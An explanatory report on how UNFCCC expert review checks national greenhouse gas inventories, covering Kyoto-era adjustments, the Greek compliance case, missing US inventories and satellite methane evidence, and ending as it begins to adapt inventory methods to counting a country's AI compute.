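Under the common rules of the enhanced transparency framework, a country submits a biennial transparency report every two years. The report contains its inventory and describes its progress towards its climate target. Developed countries also report the support they give to poorer ones. The first reports were due by 31 December 2024, according to *Lessons Learned from First Biennial Transparency Reports* (2025) by the Partnership on Transparency in the Paris Agreement (PATPA), a network of climate reporting specialists. The second are due by December 2026.

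Many countries submitted their reports late. UNFCCC's *BTR review newsletter* (2025) counts 88 submitted by the deadline and 110 by the end of September 2025. By then, 97% of countries in the Western European and Others group had reported, but only 38% of African countries had. *Transparency Outlook* (Jigme, 2026), a presentation by a secretariat manager, puts the total at 129.

Developing countries can use "flexibility" where they lack the capacity to meet a rule. Some provisions reduce what a country has to report. For example, its latest inventory year may be three years before submission, rather than the two allowed for other countries. Others make an obligation optional, such as having a quality control plan. The country decides for itself whether it needs the flexibility, but it must state which rule it is relaxing, explain what capacity it lacks, and estimate when it will be able to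 meet the rule in full.

Reviewers then have to judge a country by the relaxed rule. UNFCCC's *Conclusions from the 2nd meeting of lead reviewers of biennial transparency reports* (2025) explains how. A team makes a "recommendation" if a country breaks a mandatory rule and an "encouragement" if it doesn't follow an optional one. When a developing country uses the flexibility on dates, the team makes neither if the data are three years old, but makes a recommendation if they are four years old.

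The lead reviewers also agreed on what to do if a country uses Tier 1 for a key category. If the country's report explains that it lacks the resources for a better method, the review team only encourages it to improve. If the country explains and documents this only during the review, the team also recommends adding the explanation to the next report. If the country gives no explanation, the team recommends that it either use a suitable method or document why it has not.

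Review teams do not always apply the rules in the same way. Progress towards climate targets has been particularly hard to review consistently, because countries express their targets in many different forms. According to UNFCCC's *Lead reviewers strengthen guidance for transparency report reviews* (2026), this has led to "differing review practices". Inventories are easier to review consistently, since countries use largely the same tables and methods.

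### The simplified check in the years between

Annex I countries still submit an inventory every year, but in years when no biennial report is due, the secretariat carries out a simplified review, mostly by computer, instead of an expert team review. The secretariat has six weeks to send the country a draft, the country has four weeks to comment, and the secretariat then has four weeks to publish the result. An expert team follows up on the findings at the next full review.

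UNFCCC's *Technical review of greenhouse gas inventories of Parties included in Annex I* (2025) describes the first such cycle, which ran from 15 April to 5 August 2025 and covered 41 countries. The European Union's inventory needed no separate check because it combines those of its member states. The United States was not covered because it had not submitted an inventory. The secretariat could produce a draft by the next day, as it did for Türkiye, which submitted its inventory on 2 June.

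The check consisted of seven tests, which together produced 7,712 findings, or about 188 per country:

| What the secretariat looked for | Findings |
|---|---|
| Notation keys that differ from the previous submission | 3,250 |
| Unusual jumps from one year to the next | 1,628 |
| Sources marked "not estimated", or missing gases or sectors | 1,210 |
| Recalculations of more than 2% in a category that is not negligible | 724 |
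| Implied emission factors outside the usual range | 402 |
| New key categories | 385 |
| Sector-by-sector figures that differ from the fuel supply calculation, especially by more than 5% | 113 |

A finding is only something for the country to explain, and many findings have innocent causes. A new key category may just mean that a source has grown. The largest group of findings is changes in notation keys, for instance from "not occurring" to "not estimated". Such a change may mean that the country has discovered a gap or that somebody has corrected a label.

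To find unusual jumps, the secretariat calculates a z-score, which measures how far a year's change in emissions is from the average change:

$$z_t = \frac{\Delta_t - \bar{\Delta}}{s}$$

Here $\Delta_t$ is the change in year $t$, $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average change over the whole series, and $s$ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the changes vary. A score above 3 or below −3 counts as an outlier. If a country's cement emissions have an average annual change of zero and the changes have a standard deviation of 50,000 tonnes, a drop of 200,000 tonnes in one year gives a score of −4, and the secretariat asks the country about it.

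This test catches typing errors well, along with changes of method that a country has applied to only some years. It cannot detect a constant bias. If a country understated its cement emissions by 10% every year, each change, the average and the standard deviation would all be 10% too small, so the z-scores would be the same as for accurate figures. The test for implied emission factors would also miss an error that most developed countries share, because it calculates the usual range from their own reports, as the median plus or minus two standard deviations.

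The simplified review covers only the tables, although countries explain their methods in the written report. *Report back on requests from the first BTR LRs meeting* (Torres, 2025), a presentation by a secretariat official, describes an attempt to have AI assess the written reports. The AI answered specific questions incorrectly, so people would have had to check its answers, and the secretariat did not use it in the 2025 cycle. A proposed check of whether countries used higher-tier methods failed because the tables were not detailed enough.

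Twenty-nine of the 41 countries commented on individual findings. Thirty-three countries responded to a survey afterwards, and most of them were satisfied, particularly with the tests for jumps and unusual emission factors. Three countries complained of duplicated work because the check flagged recalculations they had already explained in their written reports.

The lead reviewers want to keep the same approach for the next cycle, in 2027, with some changes. They asked the secretariat to limit the test for unusual jumps to the latest five years (UNFCCC, *Conclusions from the 3rd meeting of lead reviewers of biennial transparency reports*, 2026). The secretariat would still need a longer series to calculate the average and standard deviation, because no value in a set of five can be more than two standard deviations from the set's average. The lead reviewers also asked the secretariat to test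 AI again for reading the written reports, if funding allows.

### How many reviews, and with what resources?

The UNFCCC (2026) list of review weeks, updated on 19 May 2026, contains 82 reviews of biennial reports, three in 2024, 47 in 2025 and 32 in 2026. Experts visited the country under review in 65 cases. China's review took place in Bonn and the United States is not on the list, so under the Paris framework no expert team has visited either of the two countries with the most AI computing capacity.

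Each review takes a team of about seven or eight experts. In the first half of 2025 the secretariat used 225 experts for 29 reviews, according to UNFCCC's *Technical Reviews Advance Climate Transparency and Reporting Capacity* (2025). By the end of September it had formed 44 teams with 335 places in all. The teams check much more than the inventory, so a review of the inventory alone would need fewer experts.

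Finishing the reports takes much longer than the review week. By the end of September 2025, teams had held 40 review weeks, but the secretariat had published only 11 reports. By the end of that year, teams had reviewed more than 25 countries outside Annex I, but the secretariat had published only 17 reports on such countries by 31 May 2026 (UNFCCC, 2026). Under the 20-week timetable of 2014, the reports on all the countries reviewed would have been published by early May.

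Reviews are short of both money and experts. The UN system funds reviewers from developing countries and countries with economies in transition, while other industrialised countries pay for their own. In its 2025 newsletter, UNFCCC reports that more and more experts from developed countries were declining invitations because they had no funding or were too busy with other work, which made it harder to assemble teams with the required balance. The secretariat also built its tool for the simplified review in Excel, in three months and without extra money, because the fully automated system it had wanted was not available.

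At their 2025 and 2026 meetings, the lead reviewers asked rich countries to keep funding the process, and all countries to release their experts from their normal duties for the whole review, including preparation and writing the report. The secretariat has also looked for savings. Jean, in *Acquired experience and lessons learned from 2024 and 2025 reviews*, describes a policy of preferring reviewers from the same region as the country under review, to reduce travel time and cost. In May 2026 the secretariat also tried reviewing four countries (Burkina Faso, Malawi, Niger and Rwanda) together in Kigali, and trained five officials from each in the reporting software on the same trip.

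## What happens when a country's figures are wrong or missing?

Under the Kyoto Protocol, reviewers could replace a faulty estimate with their own, and a committee could suspend the country from emissions trading. The parent convention and the Paris Agreement allow neither. Kyoto was stricter because the figures were used to judge whether a country had kept within a legal limit. For the first commitment period, 2008 to 2012, each industrialised country that had joined had a fixed allowance of emissions, its "assigned amount", and countries could buy and sell parts of these allowances.

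### How reviewers replaced an estimate

Governments set the rules for these replacement figures, called adjustments, in decision 20/CMP.1, which appears in the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2006). A team could adjust an estimate only if it was missing, departed from the agreed methods, or came with too little explanation for the team to judge it. The country first had a chance to fix any problems. The team had to list them within 25 weeks of the inventory's due date, and the country then had six weeks to respond. If problems remained, the team had eight weeks to calculate an adjustment, and the country had another four to accept or reject it. The protocol's Compliance Committee decided disputes.

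The team replaced as little as possible. If only the emission factor was wrong, it kept the country's activity data. If the whole estimate was missing or unusable, the team preferred a Tier 1 calculation, using sound national data if the country had supplied them and international statistics if it had not. Failing that, it could extend the trend of earlier years or use something that rises and falls with emissions, such as population or economic output. It could also infer emissions of one gas from those of another, or apply the average rate of similar countries. Reviewers were not supposed to spend much time looking for national data the country had not provided.

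The team then multiplied its result by a conservativeness factor, which depended on the uncertainty of the source and on the year:

| Uncertainty | Factor for base-year emissions | Factor for emissions in the commitment period |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| Over 10%, up to 30% | 0.94 | 1.06 |
| Over 30%, up to 50% | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| Over 50%, up to 100% | 0.82 | 1.21 |
| Over 100% | 0.73 | 1.37 |

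The factors are below 1 for the base year and above 1 for later years because of how Kyoto calculated the allowance:

$$\text{assigned amount} = \text{base-year emissions} \times \text{percentage limit} \times 5\ \text{years}$$

A country could gain from an overestimate of its base-year emissions, which gave it a larger allowance, or from an underestimate of its emissions for 2008 to 2012, which used up less of that allowance.

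Suppose the coal country from the earlier example has a limit of 92%, and burned a million tonnes of coal both in the base year and in 2010. It reports 2.80 million tonnes of carbon dioxide for the first and 2.00 million for the second, and cannot justify either figure. The reviewers use Tier 1 for both years, and the factors for a source with an uncertainty between 10% and 30%:

| Year | Country's estimate (million tonnes) | Tier 1 estimate (million tonnes) | Factor | Adjusted estimate (million tonnes) |
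|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base year | 2.80 | 2.44 | 0.94 | 2.29 |
| 2010 | 2.00 | 2.44 | 1.06 | 2.59 |

The base-year adjustment lowers the country's base-year emissions by 0.51 million tonnes and its five-year allowance by about 2.3 million. The adjustment for 2010 uses up another 0.59 million tonnes of the remaining allowance. On paper, the country's coal emissions have risen by 13%, although it burned the same amount of coal in both years.

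Reviewers could adjust an estimate only to the country's disadvantage, so they would have left it alone if the country had understated its base-year emissions or overstated its emissions in 2010. The country could replace the adjusted figure for 2010 with a better estimate of its own if it submitted the estimate no later than its inventory for 2012 and the reviewers accepted it. A base-year adjustment became permanent once the assigned amount was set.

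The factors come from the 25th and 75th percentiles of the uncertainty range, so if the range is right, actual emissions in a commitment year would still exceed the adjusted figure about one time in four. A government that knew its coal was much dirtier than the international default could get a lower emissions figure by withholding its data and accepting the adjustment than by reporting accurately. Reviewers could depart from the tables if they thought the result too lenient, but they would have needed a reason to think so. Under the decision, an adjustment does not replace the country's duty to report.

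Greece lost far more to an adjustment than the invented country did. UNFCCC's *Report of the review of the initial report of Greece* (2007) lowered the figure for the country's base-year emissions from 111.1 to 107.0 million tonnes because of problems with its estimates for fuel burned in power stations, factories, road vehicles and other sectors. An agreement within the European Community limited Greece to 125% of its base-year emissions, so the correction cut its five-year allowance from 694.1 to 668.7 million tonnes, or from an average of 138.8 to 133.7 million tonnes a year. Greece had reported emissions of 137.6 million tonnes for 2004, just below the original yearly average and well above the new one. The government did not say in time whether it accepted the adjustment, which counted as acceptance under the rules.

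### The Compliance Committee

Reviewers cannot fix some faults by correcting a number. For example, a country may publish good estimates this year but have nobody to prepare them next year. If such a problem remained unresolved after the country had a chance to fix it, the Kyoto reviewers listed it in their report as a "question of implementation", and the secretariat forwarded it to the Compliance Committee. The committee's facilitative branch gave advice and help, and its enforcement branch decided whether a country had broken the rules.

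The enforcement branch first checked that a question was supported by enough evidence, was not trivial, and concerned a requirement of the protocol. It could then call in experts and hold a hearing if the country asked for one. It issued a preliminary finding, let the country comment, and then issued a final decision. Cases that affected a country's right to trade followed a faster version of this procedure.

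### Greece, 2007 to 2008

Six experts visited Athens from 23 to 28 April 2007 to review the report Greece had submitted the previous December. The report described the National Observatory of Athens as preparing the inventory under contract to the environment ministry. On the first day, Greek officials mentioned that the contract had ended and that the government had not yet decided what would happen next.

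The reviewers asked simple questions about who would do the work, how the observatory would pass on its knowledge, and whether they could meet the new staff that week, according to one reviewer's slides (Filliger (2008), in *National System Greece*). On 28 April the ministry replied that its own air pollution division was now responsible, but gave no details about the staff and arranged no meeting. In June it sent an organisation chart and another copy of its April answer. In November it sent more general statements and proposed that the next annual review look into the matter. Greece's inventory, due on 15 April, arrived on 23 November. The reviewers published their report, which included the question of implementation, on 28 December.

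The enforcement branch voted unanimously on 22 January 2008 to take the case. Five weeks later, a week before the hearing, Greece sent what Filliger calls the first detailed description of its new system. By then the National Technical University of Athens had taken over the technical work. Filliger thought the description was very good, and it answered most of his questions, but he would not say whether the new team could do the job because nobody had yet reviewed an inventory it had prepared.

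The branch agreed with him. Its decisions are in UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2008). In a preliminary finding of 6 March, it accepted that Greece had made progress but still doubted that the staff were competent, that they could deliver on time, and that the system would survive another change of contractor. Greece objected that it could find no rule requiring a country to test a new national system before the system could count as compliant. It added that reviewers had not treated countries consistently and that Greek industry might suffer as a result. Greece had also submitted its 2008 inventory on time, but the branch replied that this alone did not prove compliance. On 17 April, the branch confirmed its finding by eight votes to one.

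The branch declared Greece non-compliant and gave it three months to submit a plan for maintaining its system through future changes. It also suspended Greece from the protocol's three market mechanisms, so it could no longer trade allowances with other countries or take part in projects that earned emission credits.

Greece sent a plan in July. A new review team visited Athens from 8 to 13 September, according to its report, attached to Greece's *Request for reinstatement of eligibility* (2008). This time the reviewers met the staff and found that the old inventory team had handed over its data. According to UNFCCC's *Decision under paragraph 2 of section X* (2008), ministry officials would stay involved throughout the university's five-year contract, substitutes would cover for staff who left, and the ministry would keep the archive. In October the branch rejected the July plan because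 it did not cover the required points. Greece submitted a revised plan on 27 October, and the branch restored its right to trade on 13 November, ending a suspension of just under seven months.

*Enforcing the Kyoto Protocol* (2007), an article published the year before, discussed whether punishing a country would bring it back into compliance. Punishment may have helped in the Greek case, but the timing suggests that the threat of it did more. Greece gave vague answers for nine months while only the reviewers were asking, then produced a proper description within weeks of the branch taking the case, before any suspension. The fault was also fairly easy to repair, since finding a competent contractor costs a government far less than closing power stations.

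### Experts or judges?

The secretariat later described the enforcement branch as "quasi-judicial", because it decided whether states had met their obligations and applied consequences fixed in advance. The role of the review teams was harder to define. Oinonen (2008), a lead reviewer, told the branch in *Introduction to the Initial Review Report of Greece* that his team's report was a technical review, "as it should be". The team had kept to that role when Greece proposed leaving the problem to the next annual review, replying that it was not the body to decide this.

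But the reviewers decided whether Greece's answers were good enough, and so whether there would be a case. Two of the four experts who then advised the branch judging Greece came from the same review team. The branch took its main concerns from the experts' advice and ordered the further visit they recommended. The adjustment to the base year took effect without a decision by the committee, although it cut Greece's allowance by 25.4 million tonnes, equal to almost a fifth of its 2004 emissions.

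There are good replies to this. Greece could have taken the adjustment to the committee if it had objected in time. The branch held its own hearing, considered evidence that the reviewers had not seen, and invited two experts from outside the team. Greece said that one of them viewed its new system more favourably. *Depoliticizing compliance*, a 2011 chapter, argues that independent bodies can make oversight of climate obligations more effective and more legitimate. Diplomats handling the Greek case might have given more weight to relations with Greece than to the missing staff list.

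Independence does not guarantee equal treatment, however, and Greece had reason to complain about this. The Compliance Committee itself said in 2008 that inconsistent reviews and a shortage of experts might seriously compromise the work it relied on. The review teams did not pass legal judgment, but their findings had legal effects, so if one team was stricter than another, one country could lose its right to trade while another kept it.

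### From penalties to persuasion

Under the convention itself, reviewers could respond to a persistent fault only by describing it in a public report. The Paris Agreement kept this approach and requires its transparency framework to be "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive". Reviewers under the agreement cannot substitute their own estimates, and a country does not lose any rights for bad figures.

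The agreement has a compliance committee, but it cannot impose penalties. If a country fails to submit a required report, the committee can take up the case on its own initiative, talk to the government, recommend a plan and publish a finding that the report is missing. If a country reports but repeatedly departs from the rules in a significant way, the committee needs that country's consent to consider the problem.

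Kyoto's experience explains some of this caution. Its limits applied only to industrialised countries, and the United States never ratified it. In 2008 the enforcement branch opened a case against Canada over the electronic registry that records a country's allowances, then dropped it after two months. But Canada was on course to exceed its emissions limit by a wide margin, and in 2011 it gave notice of withdrawal before the branch could rule on that. The strict system got Greece to fix an administrative problem, but it could not keep Canada from leaving when it faced a large bill.

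Kyoto's system was also lenient about some missing documents. By October 2008 Luxembourg was almost three years late with its national communication, a broader report on climate policy. The Compliance Committee noted this "with increasing concern".

A system with mild consequences may encourage governments to admit gaps and persuade more of them to take part. But a government that no longer cares about its reputation would have no other reason to report.

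### The missing American inventories

The United States submitted no inventory in 2025 or, so far, in 2026. According to a UNFCCC report, the other 42 Annex I Parties had all submitted their 2026 inventories by 7 August, 38 of them by the April deadline. Cyprus, Hungary and Luxembourg were up to a week late, and Russia was ten weeks late. The US row was blank in that report and is still blank in UNFCCC's *National Inventory Submissions 2026* (2026).

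The gap also distorts the group's totals. The other countries' figures add up to the 12.82 billion tonnes that UNFCCC gives for 1990, so this total and the 31% fall since then leave out the United States. The other countries together emitted 8.85 billion tonnes in 2024, while American emissions have been around 6 billion tonnes a year, so the published 2024 total omits roughly two-fifths of the group's emissions.

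American officials had prepared the 2025 inventory, and the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, obtained it under freedom-of-information law and published it. Researchers at the University of Maryland have also compiled a substitute. Both are useful for learning what the country emits, but the government submitted neither, so neither triggers a review. A review team could not question the university instead, because a university cannot compel companies to supply data or commit the government to correcting a mistake. Freedom-of-information requests, meanwhile, only work while officials still prepare an inventory.

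The United States left the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2026, a year after notifying the UN. That month the White House also announced that the country would leave the parent convention. Withdrawal from the convention takes effect one year after the UN receives formal notice, so the United States was still a party, and had to report, when the 2026 inventory was due in April. The secretariat still listed it as an Annex I Party in August.

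Kyoto's methods would have helped only a little. A review team could have estimated American carbon dioxide from fuel fairly well, since decision 20/CMP.1 allowed reviewers to use figures from the International Energy Agency. It would have relied much more on default values for methane from gas wells or nitrous oxide from soils. Adjusting a country's total also matters only if the country has an emissions allowance to compare it with, and suspension from emissions trading only hurts a country that wants to trade. The United States had no Kyoto allowance and had left the Paris Agreement.

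A long gap in reporting could also make it harder to resume. Greece's inventory was only seven months late, yet the reviewers worried most about whether the old team had passed on its data and knowledge to the new one. If the United States resumes reporting after several years, it will have to fill in the missing years and show that they are consistent with the rest of the series back to 1990. That will be much harder if the specialists have left and nobody has kept the archive.

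## Has expert review made greenhouse gas inventories more accurate?

Expert review has probably made national inventories more complete and better documented. But there is little evidence that it has brought reported totals closer to true emissions, and satellite measurements of methane point to large errors even in an inventory that experts had reviewed for about two decades.

The coal country from the earlier example shows how review can achieve one of these results without another. If reviewers notice that it has no estimate for its landfills and it adds one, its reporting becomes more complete. If they get it to use national data for its power stations instead of default values, it follows the agreed methods more closely. Its inventory becomes more accurate only if the new figures are closer to what the landfills and power stations actually emit. Even if the government follows every rule,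 its figures may be wrong because the agreed method may not suit its landfills.

### Do countries keep to the rules better than before?

*Transparency Adherence Indices* (Romain Weikmans and Aarti Gupta, *Climate Policy*, 2021) turns the findings of review teams into a score for each country. The scores are for the biennial reports that countries had submitted since 2014, not the annual inventories. The biennial reports also cover climate policy and finance. Scores varied widely, with no clear general improvement over time. Finland came first among developed countries, and the United States came last, mainly because it had not submitted its third report. Countries followed the reporting rules on emissions figures better than those on climate targets or on support for poorer countries.

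A score of this kind depends on how strict the reviewers were. FIIA, a Finnish foreign policy institute, updated the indices in *Transparency in multilateral climate governance*, which also relies on the formal reviews and does not reassess the reports independently. Some developing countries scored 100% on certain requirements, and Weikmans and Gupta ask whether those countries really have nothing left to improve. They also suspect that the causation may be reversed, and that governments that take climate policy seriously are more willing to report on it.

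People who have worked in the system are more positive. Hanle, Gillenwater and colleagues (2019) say in *Challenges and Proposed Reforms to the UNFCCC Expert Review Process* that they have seen "material improvements" in the quality of reported information as a direct result of reviews. Some of the improvement came from the recommendations, and some from reviewers applying what they had learned to their own countries' reports. The four authors have long experience of inventories and reviews, so their opinion deserves some weight, but they cannot say how much countries would have improved without review. One of the four, Tinus Pulles, had already looked for an effect on the emissions figures and found none.

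### Did the figures change?

Pulles had been a lead reviewer and had helped write the IPCC's guidelines for the energy sector. He published his test as *Did the UNFCCC review process improve the national GHG inventory submissions?* (2016), a discussion paper on the website of the Greenhouse Gas Management Institute, which trains inventory specialists. He used the inventories that Annex I Parties submitted in 2007 and from 2010 to 2014. Each submission re-estimates all earlier years, so he had five successive estimates of each country's 2008 emissions. If reviewers had been finding large errors, the later estimates should have differed greatly from the first.

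He calculated the standard deviation of the five estimates as a percentage of the country's total. Suppose a country first reported 2008 emissions of 100.0 million tonnes, then revised the figure to 100.8, 99.9, 101.1 and 100.6 million in later submissions. The standard deviation is about 0.5%, so the revisions would be small compared with a stated uncertainty of ±5%.

The real inventories looked much like this, at least when land use is excluded. Pulles puts the usual uncertainty of a national total at 3 to 8%. When he compared successive submissions sector by sector, most changes were between 0.03% and 3%, with about as many increases as decreases and no clear trend. He concluded that nobody could show that the later estimates were more accurate than the earlier ones.

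For land use, however, Australia, Austria, Denmark, Germany and Switzerland each reported a net source of emissions for 2008 in some submissions and a net sink in others. Review teams accepted these swings year after year. Pulles suspects that the IPCC's guidance for land use is incomplete, or that experts interpret it differently.

The reviews took a lot of work given how little they changed the inventories. Pulles used a survey answered by 46 reviewers and UN staff to estimate that an in-country review took about 150 working days, a centralised review 83, and a full annual cycle roughly 4,000. He compared this to "using a sledgehammer to crack a nut". He proposed that reviewers ignore any issue that would change an inventory's total by less than half, or a third, of the total's uncertainty, if the inventory met some basic conditions.

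Pulles's result has several limitations. He had no group of unreviewed countries for comparison, so he assumed that revisions were largely a response to review, either by the country's own checkers or by the UN's. Many must have come from new statistics instead, so this assumption overstates the changes due to review, but even so the changes were small. A more serious problem is that a compiler who expects questions from foreign experts may correct a mistake before submitting the inventory, and no later revision would show it. Pulles also began with the 2007 submissions because the process was still developing before then, so he would have missed any large corrections in its first years.

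His test is also too strict about what counts as an improvement. If reviewers find that a country left out a power station that produces 1% of its emissions, adding it leaves the total well within a range of ±5% but still removes a real error. The correction doesn't change the country's other errors, so they are no reason to doubt that adding the station was right.

Small corrections can also matter legally. Kyoto reviewers adjusted Greece's base-year estimate by only 3.7%, which is within the usual range of uncertainty, but the change cut the country's allowance. Pulles acknowledges that random error may decide whether a country meets or misses its target if its emissions are very close to it, but he found no country in that position in Kyoto's first period.

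Other researchers have looked at whether successive estimates converge. In *Assessing the improvement of greenhouse gases inventories*, Żebrowski, Jonas and Rovenskaya found that Austria's revised figures approached the most recent ones at an exponential rate. They assumed that the most recent figures were close to the truth, but estimates can also converge on a wrong value. Taken together, the carbon dioxide figures that the 15 older members of the European Union submitted between 2001 and 2015 vary less between revisions for recent years than for the early 1990s, but they show no sign of a fall in systematic error.

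### Checking methane from space

All these tests compare inventories with other inventories. Checking whether an inventory is right requires measuring the emissions in another way, which satellites make possible for methane. Methane absorbs certain wavelengths of sunlight, so an instrument in orbit can measure how much of the gas is in the air below it. Researchers then work backwards to the sources by a method called inversion. They start with an assumed map of emissions, use a model of the winds to calculate the concentrations it would produce, and adjust the map until the calculated concentrations fit the measured ones. Where the satellite has few clear views, the result stays close to the starting map.

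*Worldwide Inference of National Methane Emissions by Inversion of Satellite Observations* (Salata Institute, 2025) presents a study by James East and colleagues of methane emissions in 161 countries, starting from the countries' own reports to the UN. According to AllMind's news summary of the same title, human activity released 375 million tonnes of methane in 2023, about 15% more than countries had reported. Emissions from oil and gas were 32% higher than reported, and in a quarter of the countries total emissions were more than 50% higher.

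These estimates also have errors. The study puts the world's methane emissions at 598 million tonnes, including 223 million from natural sources such as wetlands. The 15% gap is about 49 million tonnes, so it would disappear if natural emissions were 22% higher than estimated. Location helps to settle this, because extra methane above a gas field is unlikely to come from wetlands. The global gap is also weak evidence about expert review, since most of these countries never had the yearly reviews that Annex I Parties have had.

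The United States is a better test. Experts had been reviewing its inventories since the early 2000s, yet satellite data for 2019 to 2024 put its human-caused methane emissions at about 37 million tonnes a year, 34% above the official inventory. For oil and gas, the gap was 64%. The usual explanation is that a few faulty wells, tanks and compressors leak far more than the rest. If so, an emission factor based on equipment in normal condition will be too low. Reviewers who check the documents and the arithmetic would miss this error if the compiler had documented the factor well and applied it correctly.

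Other evidence also suggests that inventories understate emissions. Between May 2024 and June 2025, the Environmental Defense Fund's MethaneSAT satellite observed 45 oil and gas regions that account for half of the world's onshore production. Inside Climate News' *MethaneSAT Releases First Global Assessment of Oil and Gas Climate Pollution* reports that their emissions were far above those in official inventories. The International Energy Agency estimates that the energy sector's methane emissions are about 80% higher than countries report, according to Nucleation Capital's *IEA's Global Methane Tracker 2025*. The agency finds the smallest gap in Europe, where countries report regularly and some producers base their figures on measurements. Regular reporting may well narrow the gap, but so would the measurements, and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

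China's methane figures have matched outside estimates more closely. *Observed changes in China's methane emissions linked to policy drivers* uses an inversion of satellite and ground data for 2010 to 2017 to estimate the country's human-caused methane emissions at 50 million tonnes a year, close to the 54 million that the government reported for 2014. China is not an Annex I Party and did not have yearly expert reviews. Two countries are too few to prove anything, and a correct total can hide errors that cancel out. Still, years of review did not make the other country's methane inventory accurate, and China reported a roughly correct total without them.

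### When two totals differ and neither is wrong

Part of the disagreement between emissions figures has nothing to do with error. Lamb, Andrew and colleagues, in *Differences in anthropogenic greenhouse gas emissions estimates explained*, calculated the world's average yearly emissions from 2014 to 2023 under three conventions, each of which has its own purpose:

| Purpose of the total | Emissions (billion tonnes of CO₂ equivalent a year) | 90% range |
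|---|---|---|
| Judging countries' progress under the Paris Agreement | 44.4 | ±4.9 |
| Comparing emissions with modelled paths to a temperature goal | 54.5 | ±5.6 |
| Calculating the effect on the climate | 56.4 | ±5.7 |

The second total is 23% higher than the first, although no country has made a mistake. Much of the difference comes from forests. Governments generally attribute all the carbon that managed forests absorb to human action. Modellers treat some of it as natural, such as the carbon absorbed through extra growth caused by higher carbon dioxide levels in the air. The Paris Agreement also leaves out some sources and sinks, including gases that damage the ozone layer and the carbon dioxide that old concrete slowly absorbs.

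Anyone comparing an inventory with an outside database has to account for such differences first. International shipping and aviation are a common source of error because, unlike the inventories, one widely used energy dataset includes their fuel in national totals.

Agreement between a national inventory and an emissions database can be misleading too. Lamb and colleagues point out that many databases draw on the same energy and farming statistics, and that one version of PRIMAP-hist, a well-known database, uses the national inventories themselves wherever possible. A government's figure may match such a database only because the database's figure was taken from the government's inventory.

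### Emissions that the rules leave out

Yona (2025), in *Emissions Omissions*, is more critical of these boundaries. She distinguishes the emissions that scientists can measure, those a government reports, and those it accepts responsibility for. Emissions from international flights and shipping are published separately as a "memo item" but do not count towards any country's climate target, so no government has to reduce them.

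Yona's other main example is California, which left wildfires out of the inventory it uses to track its climate goals. Over two decades, the fires emitted about as much a year, on average, as all the state's diesel vehicles. People or their equipment start most of the fires, so she argues that the state could do something about them. She compares the state's inventory to the log of a smoker who promises to quit but records only the cigarettes he bought himself.

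According to Yona, scientific estimates of global emissions are at least 30% higher than what governments account for. This gap overlaps with the differences that Lamb and colleagues attribute to convention, so the two figures should not be added. Whether it is reasonable to leave out a category depends on what the total is for. A country that wants to know whether its own policies work has good reason to leave out volcanic emissions. Leaving out international aviation is much harder to defend, because the combined total for all countries is then too low.

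A review team cannot fix this because its job is to check whether a country has followed the rules, and listing aviation fuel as a memo item follows them. Only the governments that wrote the rules can change them.

### Does it matter that reviewers do not measure emissions?

The main criticism of the review system is that reviewers check whether a country applied a method properly, but not whether the result matches its actual emissions. Pulles agrees that reviews work this way but does not consider it a fault. He thinks reviewers should tell other governments whether the figures are good enough for the agreement, which is a different task from establishing the true emissions.

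When a country uses a consistent method, a constant error cancels out of the trend. Because the country has published its method, an outsider who finds the error can trace it to a particular emission factor, and the country can then correct the whole series. An outsider could not trace the error if the government published only a total.

But the trend is right only if the error stays the same. Suppose oil companies repair their worst leaks and cut actual emissions by 30% while producing as much oil as before. An inventory that multiplies output by a fixed factor would show no change. It would also show no change if maintenance got worse and leaks increased. Consistency is therefore a weaker defence for methane leaks than for carbon dioxide from coal.

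### What if a government intends to deceive?

None of these studies tested whether reviewers would catch a government that falsified its inventory. Pulles lists deterrence of cheating among the benefits of review, but his data cannot show it, because a government that gave up a plan to cheat would look the same as one that never planned to cheat.

His finding that revisions raised emissions estimates about as often as they lowered them is mildly reassuring, since a government that wanted to report lower emissions would be more likely to revise in one direction. Reviewers could look for such a pattern, but they would not find it if a government chose a false figure at the start and kept it.

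The proposal to ignore small issues would be dangerous in a treaty between rivals. If reviewers disregarded anything below half of a 6% uncertainty, a government could leave out three sources of 2.5% each, or 7.5% of its total, and none would be large enough to pursue. Deliberate omissions all lower the total, so they don't cancel out as honest mistakes tend to. The UN's rule for sources marked "not estimated" guards against this by limiting their combined size as well as the size of each, and a compute treaty would need a similar limit.

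Checking the paperwork more thoroughly would not be enough to catch a careful deceiver, who would submit complete tables, follow every method and answer questions on time. Satellites revealed the American methane gap because they could measure the gas without relying on the government's figures. But satellite estimates can vary widely. Earlier studies put China's methane emissions at 43 to 59 million tonnes a year, so if the government had reported 45 million instead of 54 million, its figure would still have been within that range. Anyone designing a treaty that relies on outside measurements would have to establish how large a false declaration could be before anybody noticed.

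## How could inventory methods be used to count a country's AI compute?

States would need an agreed way of counting before anyone could call a declaration false. The basic calculation for emissions is easy to adapt:

$$\text{total compute} = \sum_i n_i \times p_i \times s_i$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of accelerators of type $i$, $p_i$ is the performance of one chip of that type in H100-equivalents, and $s_i$ is the share of those chips in service. If a country had 10,000 chips rated at 2.3 H100-equivalents each, and 90% of them were in service, it would declare 20,700 H100-equivalents.

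In a count of AI compute, the number of chips would replace activity data, and performance per chip would replace the emission factor. The share of chips in service resembles the share of carbon that burns. Inventory compilers can usually ignore the share that burns when they count emissions from coal, but the share of chips in service can matter because chips may sit in a warehouse for months.

Chips also differ from coal in where the main uncertainty lies. The coal country knew its tonnage to within 5% but the heat content of its coal only to within about 20%. For chips, the factor is easy to find, because the maker's spec sheet gives one rating for every chip of a type, whichever country it is in. A government is less likely to know how many chips its companies hold, where they are and whether they work, so better methods would mainly improve the count.

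### Three tiers for chips

A compute inventory could have three tiers, like an emissions inventory. At Tier 1, a government would multiply the total number of chips in sales or trade records by an international default figure for performance per chip. At Tier 2, every data centre operator would report its chips by type. At Tier 3, the government would keep a registry of individual chips, and auditors would check it.

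Suppose an invented country starts at Tier 1. Its records suggest that it has 100,000 accelerators, give or take 30%. It does not know which types they are, so it counts each as 1.0 H100-equivalent, a default with an uncertainty of 40%. The formula for multiplied quantities gives:

$$U = \sqrt{30^2 + 40^2} = 50\%$$

The country therefore has somewhere between 50,000 and 150,000 H100-equivalents. It then asks its data centres for returns, which are the basis for a Tier 2 estimate:

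| Chip type | Number | H100-equivalents per chip | Subtotal | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
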